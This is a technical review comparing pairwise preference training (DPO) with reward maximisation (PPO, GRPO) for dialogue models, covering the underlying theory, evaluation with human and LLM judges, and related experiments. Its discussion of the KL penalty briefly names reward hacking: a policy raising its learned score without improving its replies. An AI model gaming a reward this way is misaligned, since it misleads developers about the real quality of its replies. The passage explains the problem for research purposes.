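# Pairwise preference training and scalar reward maximisation for dialogue quality

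## How dialogue models are trained on comparisons and on scores

A dialogue model is a language model that writes the next turn of a conversation. Developers usually train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and then train it further on example replies of the kind they want, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model writes grammatical replies and mostly stays on topic, but the examples don't show which of two acceptable replies people would prefer. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add that this kind of training does not distinguish major errors from minor ones.

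In preference training, the next stage, people or another language model standing in for them judge replies, and developers adjust the dialogue model to give more probability to the replies that did well. The two main methods are pairwise preference training and scalar reward maximisation. Pairwise preference training works directly on pairs of replies to the same context, with one marked as preferred. Scalar reward maximisation assigns each reply a single number and makes replies with high numbers more likely. That number usually comes from a model that developers have fitted to pairwise comparisons, so both methods usually rely on the same kind of judgement.

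### One message, two replies

Suppose a user tells an airline's assistant that the airline has cancelled tomorrow's flight to Lisbon, and asks whether they can still arrive by Thursday. The model produces two candidate replies. Reply A offers a seat on the Wednesday evening flight and asks whether to move the booking. Reply B says only, "I'm sorry to hear that. Cancellations can be very frustrating." A person marks A as better. Both methods start from records like this one, which contain the context, the preferred reply and the rejected reply.

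In reinforcement learning, the dialogue model is called a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so even a good reply of thirty tokens has a tiny probability. Both methods therefore compare a reply's probability under the dialogue model with its probability under a reference model, a frozen copy of the dialogue model from before preference training.

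Developers have practical reasons for collecting comparisons instead of scores. The absolute quality of a reply depends on several things, including coherence and conciseness, and Amini and colleagues note that this makes scores hard to collect for tasks such as dialogue. A single ranking also yields several comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between four and nine replies at a time. Each pair of replies in a ranking gives one comparison, so four replies give six comparisons and nine give 36.

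### Maximising a score

The scalar route begins by turning comparisons into a reward model, a network that reads a context and a reply and outputs one number. What connects the number to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores. Write $x$ for the context and $r(x,A)$ for the score of reply A. The formula, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it, is then

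$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives it about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,A) - r(x,B))$ averaged over all the pairs.

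The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score does not change its predictions. The InstructGPT developers set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the example replies written by their labellers averaged zero. A reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards. For example, a reply with a reward of 3 should be preferred to one with a reward of 2 about 73% of the time.

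With the reward model in place, the policy writes fresh replies to the Lisbon message and the reward model scores them. Developers want a high expected score from a policy that stays close to the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The term after the minus sign is the KL penalty. It is $\beta$ times the average, over the policy's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. If the policy writes a reply four times as often as the reference model would, the logarithm is about 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the usual setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the penalty for that reply is about 0.07 points of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including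 the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The wider problem of raising the score without improving the dialogue is called reward hacking.

Text consists of discrete choices, so the objective has no simple gradient and developers use reinforcement learning. For years, the usual algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). When PPO is applied to text, each reply is an episode and each token is an action. The reward model usually scores only the finished reply, so PPO has to divide the credit among the tokens. To do this, it trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the final score from a partial reply. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the result after that token was than the value model had predicted.

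Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. The danger lies in moving too far on the evidence of one batch of samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, limited each move by maximising, for every action,

$$\min\big(\rho_t\, a_t,\ \ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, a_t\big)$$

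Here $a_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when it was sampled, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The objective stops rising once the probability goes above 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or below 0.08 if it is negative. Moves in the wrong direction are not clipped, so the algorithm can still correct them. Clipping limits the change within one round of updates, whereas the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model.

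Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) saves memory by dropping the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The policy generates several replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and a reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the reply receives that advantage. GRPO uses the same clipping as PPO, but adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

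Suppose four replies to the Lisbon message score 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation (dividing by four, not three) is about 2.24, so the advantages are about -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 12, 14, 16 and 18 would give the same advantages, because only the scores' relative standing within the group matters, including their relative spacing. If the best reply had scored 20 instead of 8, the average would be 8, and training would make the reply that scored 6 less likely instead of more likely. In a group of two replies, the spacing has no effect. Unless the scores tie, the advantages are +1 and -1 whatever the gap, so a method that nominally maximises a score uses only the order of the pair.

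Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the replies' scores differ little, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Scores of 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 would put the best and worst replies at about 1.41 and -1.41, further from zero than in the example above, even though differences that small may be noise in the reward model. Some researchers leave out the division, including Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*.

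### Training directly on the pair

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does away with both the separate reward model and the sampling of fresh replies. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same KL-penalised objective, on the assumption that the Bradley-Terry model holds. For the Lisbon pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

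The fraction $\pi(A \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)$ is how many times more probable reply A is under the policy than under the reference model. Its logarithm, multiplied by $\beta$, replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley-Terry formula, and Rafailov and colleagues call it an implicit reward. The loss subtracts B's implicit reward from A's, and the logistic function turns the difference into the probability of the recorded choice under these rewards. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the probability is high.

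At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69, the value for a coin toss. Suppose training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards become about 0.07 and -0.07, the probability of the recorded choice rises to 53%, and the loss falls to about 0.63. To raise that probability to 90%, the policy would have to shift the odds of A against B by a factor of about 3.5 billion, though over a thirty-token reply this is only roughly a doubling for each token.

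Each update pushes the probability of the preferred reply, A, up and that of B down. The push is larger the more B's implicit reward exceeds A's, and almost zero when the policy already ranks A above B by a wide margin. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, the probability of A can fall even while its lead over B grows, which is called likelihood displacement.

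A pair also does not record how much better the preferred reply was. DPO treats a slight preference for one polite phrasing over another exactly as it treats the preference for a civil reply over an abusive one. To address this, Amini and colleagues modified the loss to subtract an offset inside the logistic function. The offset grows with the difference between the two replies' scores, so the model must favour the better reply by a wider margin when the preference is strong. This method still trains on pairs, but it also uses scores.

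### Three choices that comparisons run together

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a table comparing classic reinforcement learning from human feedback with DPO on six points, including whether the reward is explicit or implicit and whether the policy learns from new replies or a fixed set. The table accurately describes the two methods as developers commonly run them. It also shows why directly comparing DPO with PPO is hard to interpret, since any of the points on which the methods differ could cause a difference in the resulting dialogue. The form of the feedback, how it is used, and the source of the replies are three choices that need to be considered separately.

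A judge can compare two replies or give each an absolute score, and the two formats often yield different verdicts. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5 rate single replies from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between the same replies in pairs. The ranking implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice in 58% of the human comparisons and 59.4% of those by GPT-3.5. These figures include cases where one format gave a tie and the other a winner, so outright reversals were less common. The mismatches were mostly between replies that the judges saw as close in quality.

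Another weakness of ratings is that people use the same scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied aesthetic judgements rather than dialogue, found that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. The share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators who compared pairs agreed more closely with one another. Ratings can still be used to train a reward model, and Bansal and colleagues fitted one to them using squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry formula. *DeepSeekMath* notes that reward models typically learn from comparisons.

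Developers can use feedback of any form to train directly on pairs or convert it into a score for the model to maximise. Lanchantin and colleagues illustrate this by using the same reward model for both methods. They used its scores as rewards for GRPO, but for DPO they used the scores only to pick the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt. The two methods therefore differed in their algorithm and in how much of the reward model's output they used.

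Offline data is a fixed set of replies that developers collected before training, often from a different model. On-policy data consists of replies sampled from the policy as it trains. PPO and GRPO need on-policy data, or something very close to it. DPO can use either, because its loss does not depend on where the pair came from. The choice matters because the policy changes during training. Once it has stopped generating anything like the rejected reply in a fixed pair, training on that pair keeps lowering the probability of a reply that would never have appeared, and does not correct what the policy generates instead. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists DPO variants that address this by collecting new pairs from the current policy.

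Lanchantin and colleagues vary how often they copy the latest weights into the model that writes the training replies. They do this after every step, after every 5, 10 or 100 steps, or never. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) makes a simpler comparison between offline and online DPO, using identical settings so that only the training data differs.

| Arrangement | Form of feedback | Use of feedback | Source of replies |
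|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward model fitted to comparisons | Comparisons | Score to maximise | On-policy |
| PPO, reward model fitted to ratings | Absolute scores | Score to maximise | On-policy |
| Standard DPO | Comparisons | Directly on pairs | Offline |
| Online DPO, pairs picked by a reward model | Scores reduced to an order | Directly on pairs | On-policy |

Comparing PPO with standard DPO varies both how the feedback is used and where the training replies come from, even if the same people supplied the preference comparisons. Comparing online DPO with GRPO, using the same reward model for both, comes much closer to testing the algorithm alone.

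### Measuring the quality of a reply

Fluency is how natural and well-formed a text reads, and its most common automatic measure is perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a given language model. It equals $e$ raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the token probabilities. A reply whose tokens each had a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one whose tokens each had a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Garbled text contains improbable tokens and so has a high perplexity, which makes the measure useful for detecting a model that has broken down.

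Low perplexity is still a poor target. Stock phrases are highly predictable, so reply B, with its apology and its remark about frustration, could well have a lower perplexity than reply A, which mentions a particular flight on a particular evening. Dialogue researchers saw the same effect in training before preference methods existed. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*, describe how models trained to maximise the likelihood of human replies drifted towards safe answers such as "I don't know", which fit almost any context. Perplexity has the same bias because it is likelihood expressed on another scale.

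Coherence is separate from fluency. A coherent reply follows from the conversation so far and agrees with it. "Lisbon has mild winters and excellent seafood" is perfect English but useless to the stranded passenger. Perplexity computed on that sentence alone does not detect the problem, and computing it with the conversation as context helps only in part, because the reply does mention Lisbon. One of Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke's systems gives an incoherent reply after one speaker says that somebody was not his father and the other asks "what?". It answers "you said he was a singer", which is fluent but unrelated to what came before. Elsewhere the same system produces a string of repeated "you"s, which is a failure of fluency. Annotators rated replies from 0 to 2 and gave 0 to both irrelevant and disfluent ones, so a system's average score cannot show which fault it has.

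Because automatic measures miss so much, researchers turn to human judges and again have to choose between ratings and comparisons. Ratings show how good a reply is and, if the scale has separate parts, what is wrong with it. Comparisons pick up small differences more easily. Two of the systems that Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke tested had nearly equal average ratings, 0.53 and 0.54, but annotators who saw replies from both side by side preferred the higher-rated system's in 36% of cases and the other's in 27%, and called the rest even. Researchers usually summarise such choices as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's reply. A win rate always depends on the other model in the comparison and doesn't measure absolute quality, since both replies may be bad.

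Human judgement is noisy in either format. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke report that their annotators' agreement was about 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and attribute this to the short contexts of one or two utterances. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They also had to guess what the users who had written the prompts wanted.

An evaluation can favour the reward model trained on the same kind of feedback. Bansal and colleagues fitted one reward model to GPT-3.5's rankings and another to its ratings, then used each to pick the best of several replies from the same unchanged language model. When people compared replies, those picked by the ranking-based model led the plain language model's by 11.2 percentage points, and those picked by the rating-based model led by 5.3. When people rated replies, the leads were 4 and 5 points. If a study trains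 on pairs and evaluates by win rate, some of its result may come from using the same format for both.

Many recent studies replace the human judge with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares replies. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn conversation, traces the practice to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues on which strong LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found lower agreement, with GPT-3.5 matching the human majority in 60.5% of comparisons. A fourth human annotator matched that majority in only 62.7%, so most of the shortfall came from the difficulty of the comparisons.

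LLM judges have two well-known biases. Some favour longer replies, even wordy ones that are less accurate, which is a particular problem here because preference training can itself change reply length. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark that uses an LLM judge, has a length-controlled win rate to correct for length bias. A judge may also prefer whichever reply comes first (or second), regardless of content. To deal with this position bias, Bansal and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdict flipped. They found no sign of length bias in their data, which suggests that its strength varies with the judge and the replies.

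All of these measures can apply to one reply or to a whole conversation, and the results may differ. MT-Bench is largely what the survey by Li, Shen and colleagues calls static evaluation, in which the transcript is fixed in advance and the model's reply doesn't affect what the user writes next. In an interactive evaluation, a person or a user simulator (a language model playing the user) responds to the model's reply. For example, another reply to the Lisbon message might only ask whether the passenger could leave from another airport. That reply looks unhelpful next to reply A, but it might lead to an earlier arrival by the end of the conversation, which only an interactive evaluation could show.

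Training, too, often covers only a single reply. In the InstructGPT set-up, an episode ends after the model answers one prompt, and Lanchantin and colleagues took their open-ended prompts from the opening messages of conversations. In such training, a clarifying question is rewarded only if the judge rates the question itself highly, because there is no later turn in which it could help.

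## What theory predicts about the two methods

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the objective that PPO maximises, so under ideal conditions both methods lead to the same policy. The derivation shows which conditions this requires, and most of the later theory is about what happens when one of them fails.

### Why both methods have the same best policy

For a single context $x$, the KL-penalised objective is an average over the policy's replies:

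$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left(r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

To find the policy that maximises it, multiply each reply's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

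Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this new distribution:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression for the reward turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

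In the stranded passenger example, reply A offers the Wednesday flight, reply B only apologises, and reply C remarks on Lisbon's mild winters. Suppose their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta$ is 1. The multipliers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the best policy writes A with probability 0.665, B with 0.245 and C with 0.090. Because of the KL penalty, it still sometimes writes the worse replies. Halving $\beta$ would raise A's probability to 0.867 and cut C's to 0.016.

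With a real language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply, which is far too expensive to compute. DPO doesn't need it. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for all replies to one context, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

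In the example, the two log-ratios are 0.69 and -0.31. They differ by 1, as the true rewards do, which gives A a 73% chance of winning. The DPO loss replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, and minimising it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function matches the implicit reward of some policy, up to an amount that depends only on the context, so writing the reward this way loses no generality.

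The equivalence requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the comparisons cover every reply the policy might write. The models must also be able to represent the solution, and training must find it.

### Replies missing from the data

Suppose raters compare A with B but never see C. However many comparisons they make, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, which should be 2.72. The ideal policy has that ratio, but so does a policy that writes A 7.3% of the time, B 2.7% and C 90%. Both policies have the same loss, so the comparisons can't rule out a model that usually answers the passenger with C, a remark about the weather.

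A reward model fitted to the same comparisons learns only that A is worth one point more than B. Its score for C depends on how the network generalises. If it wrongly scores C at 4, the policy that maximises the penalised objective produces C about 84% of the time. A score of 4.51 would give the 90% policy exactly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves more generally that both methods have the same set of best solutions if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and the optimisation is exact. This holds regardless of the coverage or number of comparisons.

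The uniform reference model makes reward maximisation look worse in this example than it usually would. A trained model would seldom write something as irrelevant as C, so suppose the reference probability of C is 0.001 and A and B share the rest equally. The DPO loss of the 90% policy does not change. But if the reward model scores C at 4, the best policy now writes C only about 1% of the time, because the KL penalty discourages replies that the reference model almost never writes. The reward model would have to score C at about 10.7 for the best policy to write it 90% of the time.

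Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a related result, that DPO needs broader data coverage than online reinforcement learning. They measure coverage by how many times more probable a reply can be under a policy than under the reference model, which they assume also generated the replies in the data. DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if this ratio is bounded across all possible policies. Online reinforcement learning needs the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Without full coverage, a policy trained with DPO can have infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though DPO's loss is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence. They add that limiting the KL divergence does not by itself ensure coverage, because the probability ratio for a single reply can still be exponentially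 large.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), by Xu, Fu and colleagues, makes a stronger-sounding claim. Its Theorem 4.1 states that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that do so. "PPO" here means perfect maximisation of the penalised reward. The proof of the second half uses three possible replies. The reference model writes the first two equally often and never writes the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first reply beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second reply has zero probability, so a policy that writes the first reply 10% of the time and the third 90% minimises it. PPO cannot produce this policy, because its best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by some factor, which leaves the third reply at zero.

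The counterexample depends on that zero probability. Language models normally give every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, in which case some reward, however absurd, would lead PPO to the same bad policy. Song and colleagues also object that the construction lets DPO's implicit reward be wrong by any amount and assumes that the first reply always beats the second. Under Bradley-Terry, that would require an infinite difference in reward. Their own proof avoids both assumptions. In practice, the two methods therefore differ only in degree, since a reward model must make a much larger mistake to overcome the KL penalty.

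Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible replies, where the comparisons covered only some pairs. DPO raised the probability of one reply outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some unseen replies, but PPO kept their probabilities low. The experiment changes both the training algorithm and the source of the replies, so it does not separate their effects.

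On-policy sampling also helps if somebody checks the samples. Once the policy begins to write C, a rater can mark it as worse than A, which adds the missing comparison to the next round of training. Sampling alone does not correct the error, because a reward model that scored C at 4 before training will score it at 4 again when the policy writes it, and training will make C more likely.

### Models that cannot represent the answer

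In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and study models that are too limited to represent the true reward or the best policy. Both methods learn from the same kind of pairwise judgements, and a policy's score is its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
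|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | The methods tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | Reward maximisation does at least as well | Either can win |

A weak reward model harms only the scalar method, because DPO doesn't use one. A weak policy can affect the two methods differently. In the earlier example of three replies with a uniform reference model, suppose the policy cannot distinguish B from C and has to give them equal probability. Suppose also that C is now abusive, with a true reward of -6. With unlimited comparisons that include C, an adequate reward model learns all three rewards, and maximising the penalised reward gives A a probability of 97.8% and C 1.1%. DPO gives A 76.3% and C 11.9%.

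The difference arises because DPO must fit one gap in implicit reward to two kinds of comparison. A should beat B 73% of the time and C almost always, and the best compromise is a win rate of about 87% against each. Whether C is slightly or extremely abusive hardly changes that compromise, because C loses almost every comparison either way. Reward maximisation uses the size of the reward, so it avoids the shared option more strongly as C gets worse.

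Collecting new pairs doesn't necessarily help. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO also does no better than reward maximisation when only the policy is too weak. They construct a case in which it does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to speed up convergence. Online sampling can help when the reward model and the policy are both too weak. If their limits match, reward maximisation and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO beats both in some environments.

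At equal size, the policy is more likely to be the weak model. A reward model needs to judge only finished replies. A policy writes one token at a time, so the probability of an opening such as "I'm" must already reflect the value of everything that could follow. Shi and colleagues write that value as the recursive form of

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\,y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

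where the average runs over the reference model's continuations of the opening. With $\beta$ at 1, suppose half of those continuations are worth 2 and half are worth 0. The opening is then worth 1.43. If only a tenth are worth 2, it is worth 0.49, although no finished reply has changed in value. The policy must learn this mixture of people's preferences and the reference model's habits.

Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from a safety dataset and an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. Both methods trained on newly generated replies, so the comparison came close to isolating the effect of using an explicit reward model. Reward maximisation did better than online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, but worse when they instead froze most of the reward model. The results match the table, but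 the researchers created these weaknesses deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often models in ordinary use have them.

### Too few comparisons

With limited data, even a model that can represent the right answer may not learn it. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple setting where rewards are linear in $d_R$ features and the logarithms of the policy's probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to a normalising constant. With $n$ comparisons, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for reward maximisation and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO. If $\beta$ is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the second expression becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, so the method with fewer features to learn has the advantage. If the true reward is not linear, reward maximisation has an extra error that more data does not reduce. DPO's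 extra error is proportional to $\beta$, which developers can lower as they collect more comparisons.

Shi and colleagues found a possible gap between the two methods even when both models have the same number of features, $d$. In their example, each reply has two tokens, and the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only $k$ of the features. DPO's squared error in estimating the reward is at least proportional to $d/n$, because the value of the continuations spreads the reward over many features. An explicit reward model can reduce this error to roughly $k \log d / n$. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that about 4% to 8% of features matter in a fine-tuned reward model. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 345, so the explicit reward model's error would be about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants.

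That rate requires an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many features. For a practical alternative, the proof guarantees only an error proportional to $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies once $n$ is at least on the order of $d^2$, and with that much data the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect explicit reward models to need less data, but it does not prove this for reward models fitted in the usual way. Shi and colleagues tested the difference more directly by training the same GPT-2 model both ways on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. The explicit reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

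### Why a detour through a reward model might help

A reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons used to fit it, so labelling new replies with it adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines why online training still tends to perform better. Its experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and trained with DPO throughout. For the online version, the researchers sampled 25 summaries per post, scored them with a reward model fitted to the original comparisons, and trained on the best and worst. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

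The researchers favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Fitting a reward model first gives a simple way to score summaries, and reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best under simple scoring rules, whereas offline DPO searches the whole space of policies. Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. A model that scored whole replies also predicted held-out preferences better than an otherwise identical one whose score had to be a sum over tokens.

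The researchers then tested two cases in which judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. For two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. It brought no improvement when the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary, which a judge can compute only by knowing that summary. These are good tests because the explanation predicted no improvement in either case. They don't rule out every alternative, though, and the two-word experiment also replaced human preferences with GPT-4o's.

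These findings are consistent with the proof by Shi and colleagues that online DPO may fail to help a weak policy. In their theory, each new pair is labelled using the true preference probabilities, whereas online DPO in the summarisation experiments used a learned reward model, which is the main component of the scalar method.

### When training stops short of the optimum

The two methods are equivalent in their best policy, but this does not guarantee that an algorithm will find it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that $\beta \log Z(x)$ acts as a baseline for the reward. Leaving it out does not change the best policy but can make the updates very noisy. PPO usually replaces it with a learned value model, which can be hard to train, while DPO needs no baseline. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO's loss approximates the true objective with suitable sampling, but the approximation gets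 worse as rewards grow. In their GPT-2 experiments, reward maximisation had a clear lead when the reward was multiplied by 4 instead of 0.4.

The derivation holds only approximately for GRPO, because dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation is roughly equivalent to using a different $\beta$ for each prompt.

### Preferences that no score can express

Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption affects both methods, because standard DPO and standard reward models both depend on it. Suppose raters compare a brief, a warm and a detailed reply to the passenger. From best to worst, 40% rank them brief, warm, detailed; 40% rank them detailed, brief, warm; and 20% rank them warm, detailed, brief. Each rater is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, with 80% preferring brief to warm, 60% preferring warm to detailed, and 60% preferring detailed to brief. No set of scores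 can reproduce this cycle, because brief would have to score higher than warm, warm higher than detailed, and detailed higher than brief.

A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives the brief reply the highest score, because it wins most often overall. A policy that maximised this score without a penalty would always write the brief reply, even though 60% of raters prefer the detailed one. An alternative aim is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. Rafailov and colleagues mention this aim, which comes from earlier work on learning from comparisons. Such a policy is called a von Neumann winner. It is also a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the rater's preference, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. In this example, the policy writes the detailed reply 60% of the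 time and each of the others 20%, and it wins exactly half the time against any of the three replies. MTPO, an algorithm for multi-turn dialogue, extends the aim to whole conversations.

Another failure appears when raters choose from more than two replies. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding another option does not change the relative odds of the existing ones. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem with guesses at someone's favourite pet. If people divide equally between "dog" and "cat", adding "feline" should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" at one half, but the model predicts one third for each.

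The error can reverse a preference. In one of their examples, 60% of people prefer one kind of message and 40% prefer another, and raters choose from two messages of the more popular kind and one of the less popular kind. The two popular messages split the 60% evenly, so each receives 30% of the choices, while the less popular message receives 40%. Both reward learning and DPO then favour the message that most people like less. With only one message of each kind, both methods get the order right. Turning the three-way choices into pairs, by matching the winner with each loser, would not remove the error, because the less popular message would still win more often than it lost against each of the others. Full rankings avoid the problem when developers split them into pairs, as the InstructGPT developers did, because the pairs include each rater's preference between every two messages.

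The same researchers found the effect in a neural reward model. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters who preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each training question instead came with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, accuracy fell below 50%. The experiment used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. It also varied the form of the feedback, not the training algorithm.

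### Predictions for experiments

If coverage is the main cause of the gap, standard DPO should do worst when its pairs come from a model that writes very differently from the policy. Fresh pairs should close much of the gap if the person or model labelling them can recognise bad replies that were not covered in the original data. The theory is about reward rather than fluency or coherence, but it suggests looking for damage in replies unlike those in the data. When likelihood displacement occurs, researchers should also record which replies gain the probability that the preferred reply loses.

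The work on limited models makes different predictions, which researchers can test by giving both methods fresh replies and the same preference labels. A smaller policy should then favour reward maximisation, and a smaller reward model should favour DPO. Fewer comparisons should favour an explicit reward model, provided it generalises well. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also predicts that online training will have a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, including multi-turn conversations, where writing a good sequence of replies may be much harder than recognising one.

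If raters' preferences form cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A), switching between DPO and PPO should not fix this, since both assume a single score for each reply. A policy trained successfully towards the Nash equilibrium should win at least half of its comparisons against a policy trained with either method, even if a reward model scores it lower on average.

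## Experiments that train the same dialogue model both ways

To test these predictions on dialogue, researchers need to train the same starting model with both methods and compare the replies. Few have done this with conversation quality as the target. Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*. They trained each of two 7-billion-parameter Japanese chat models, calm and youri, with both PPO and DPO. They did this separately for twelve impressions that a conversation can leave, for a total of 48 runs.

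### Training for twelve impressions

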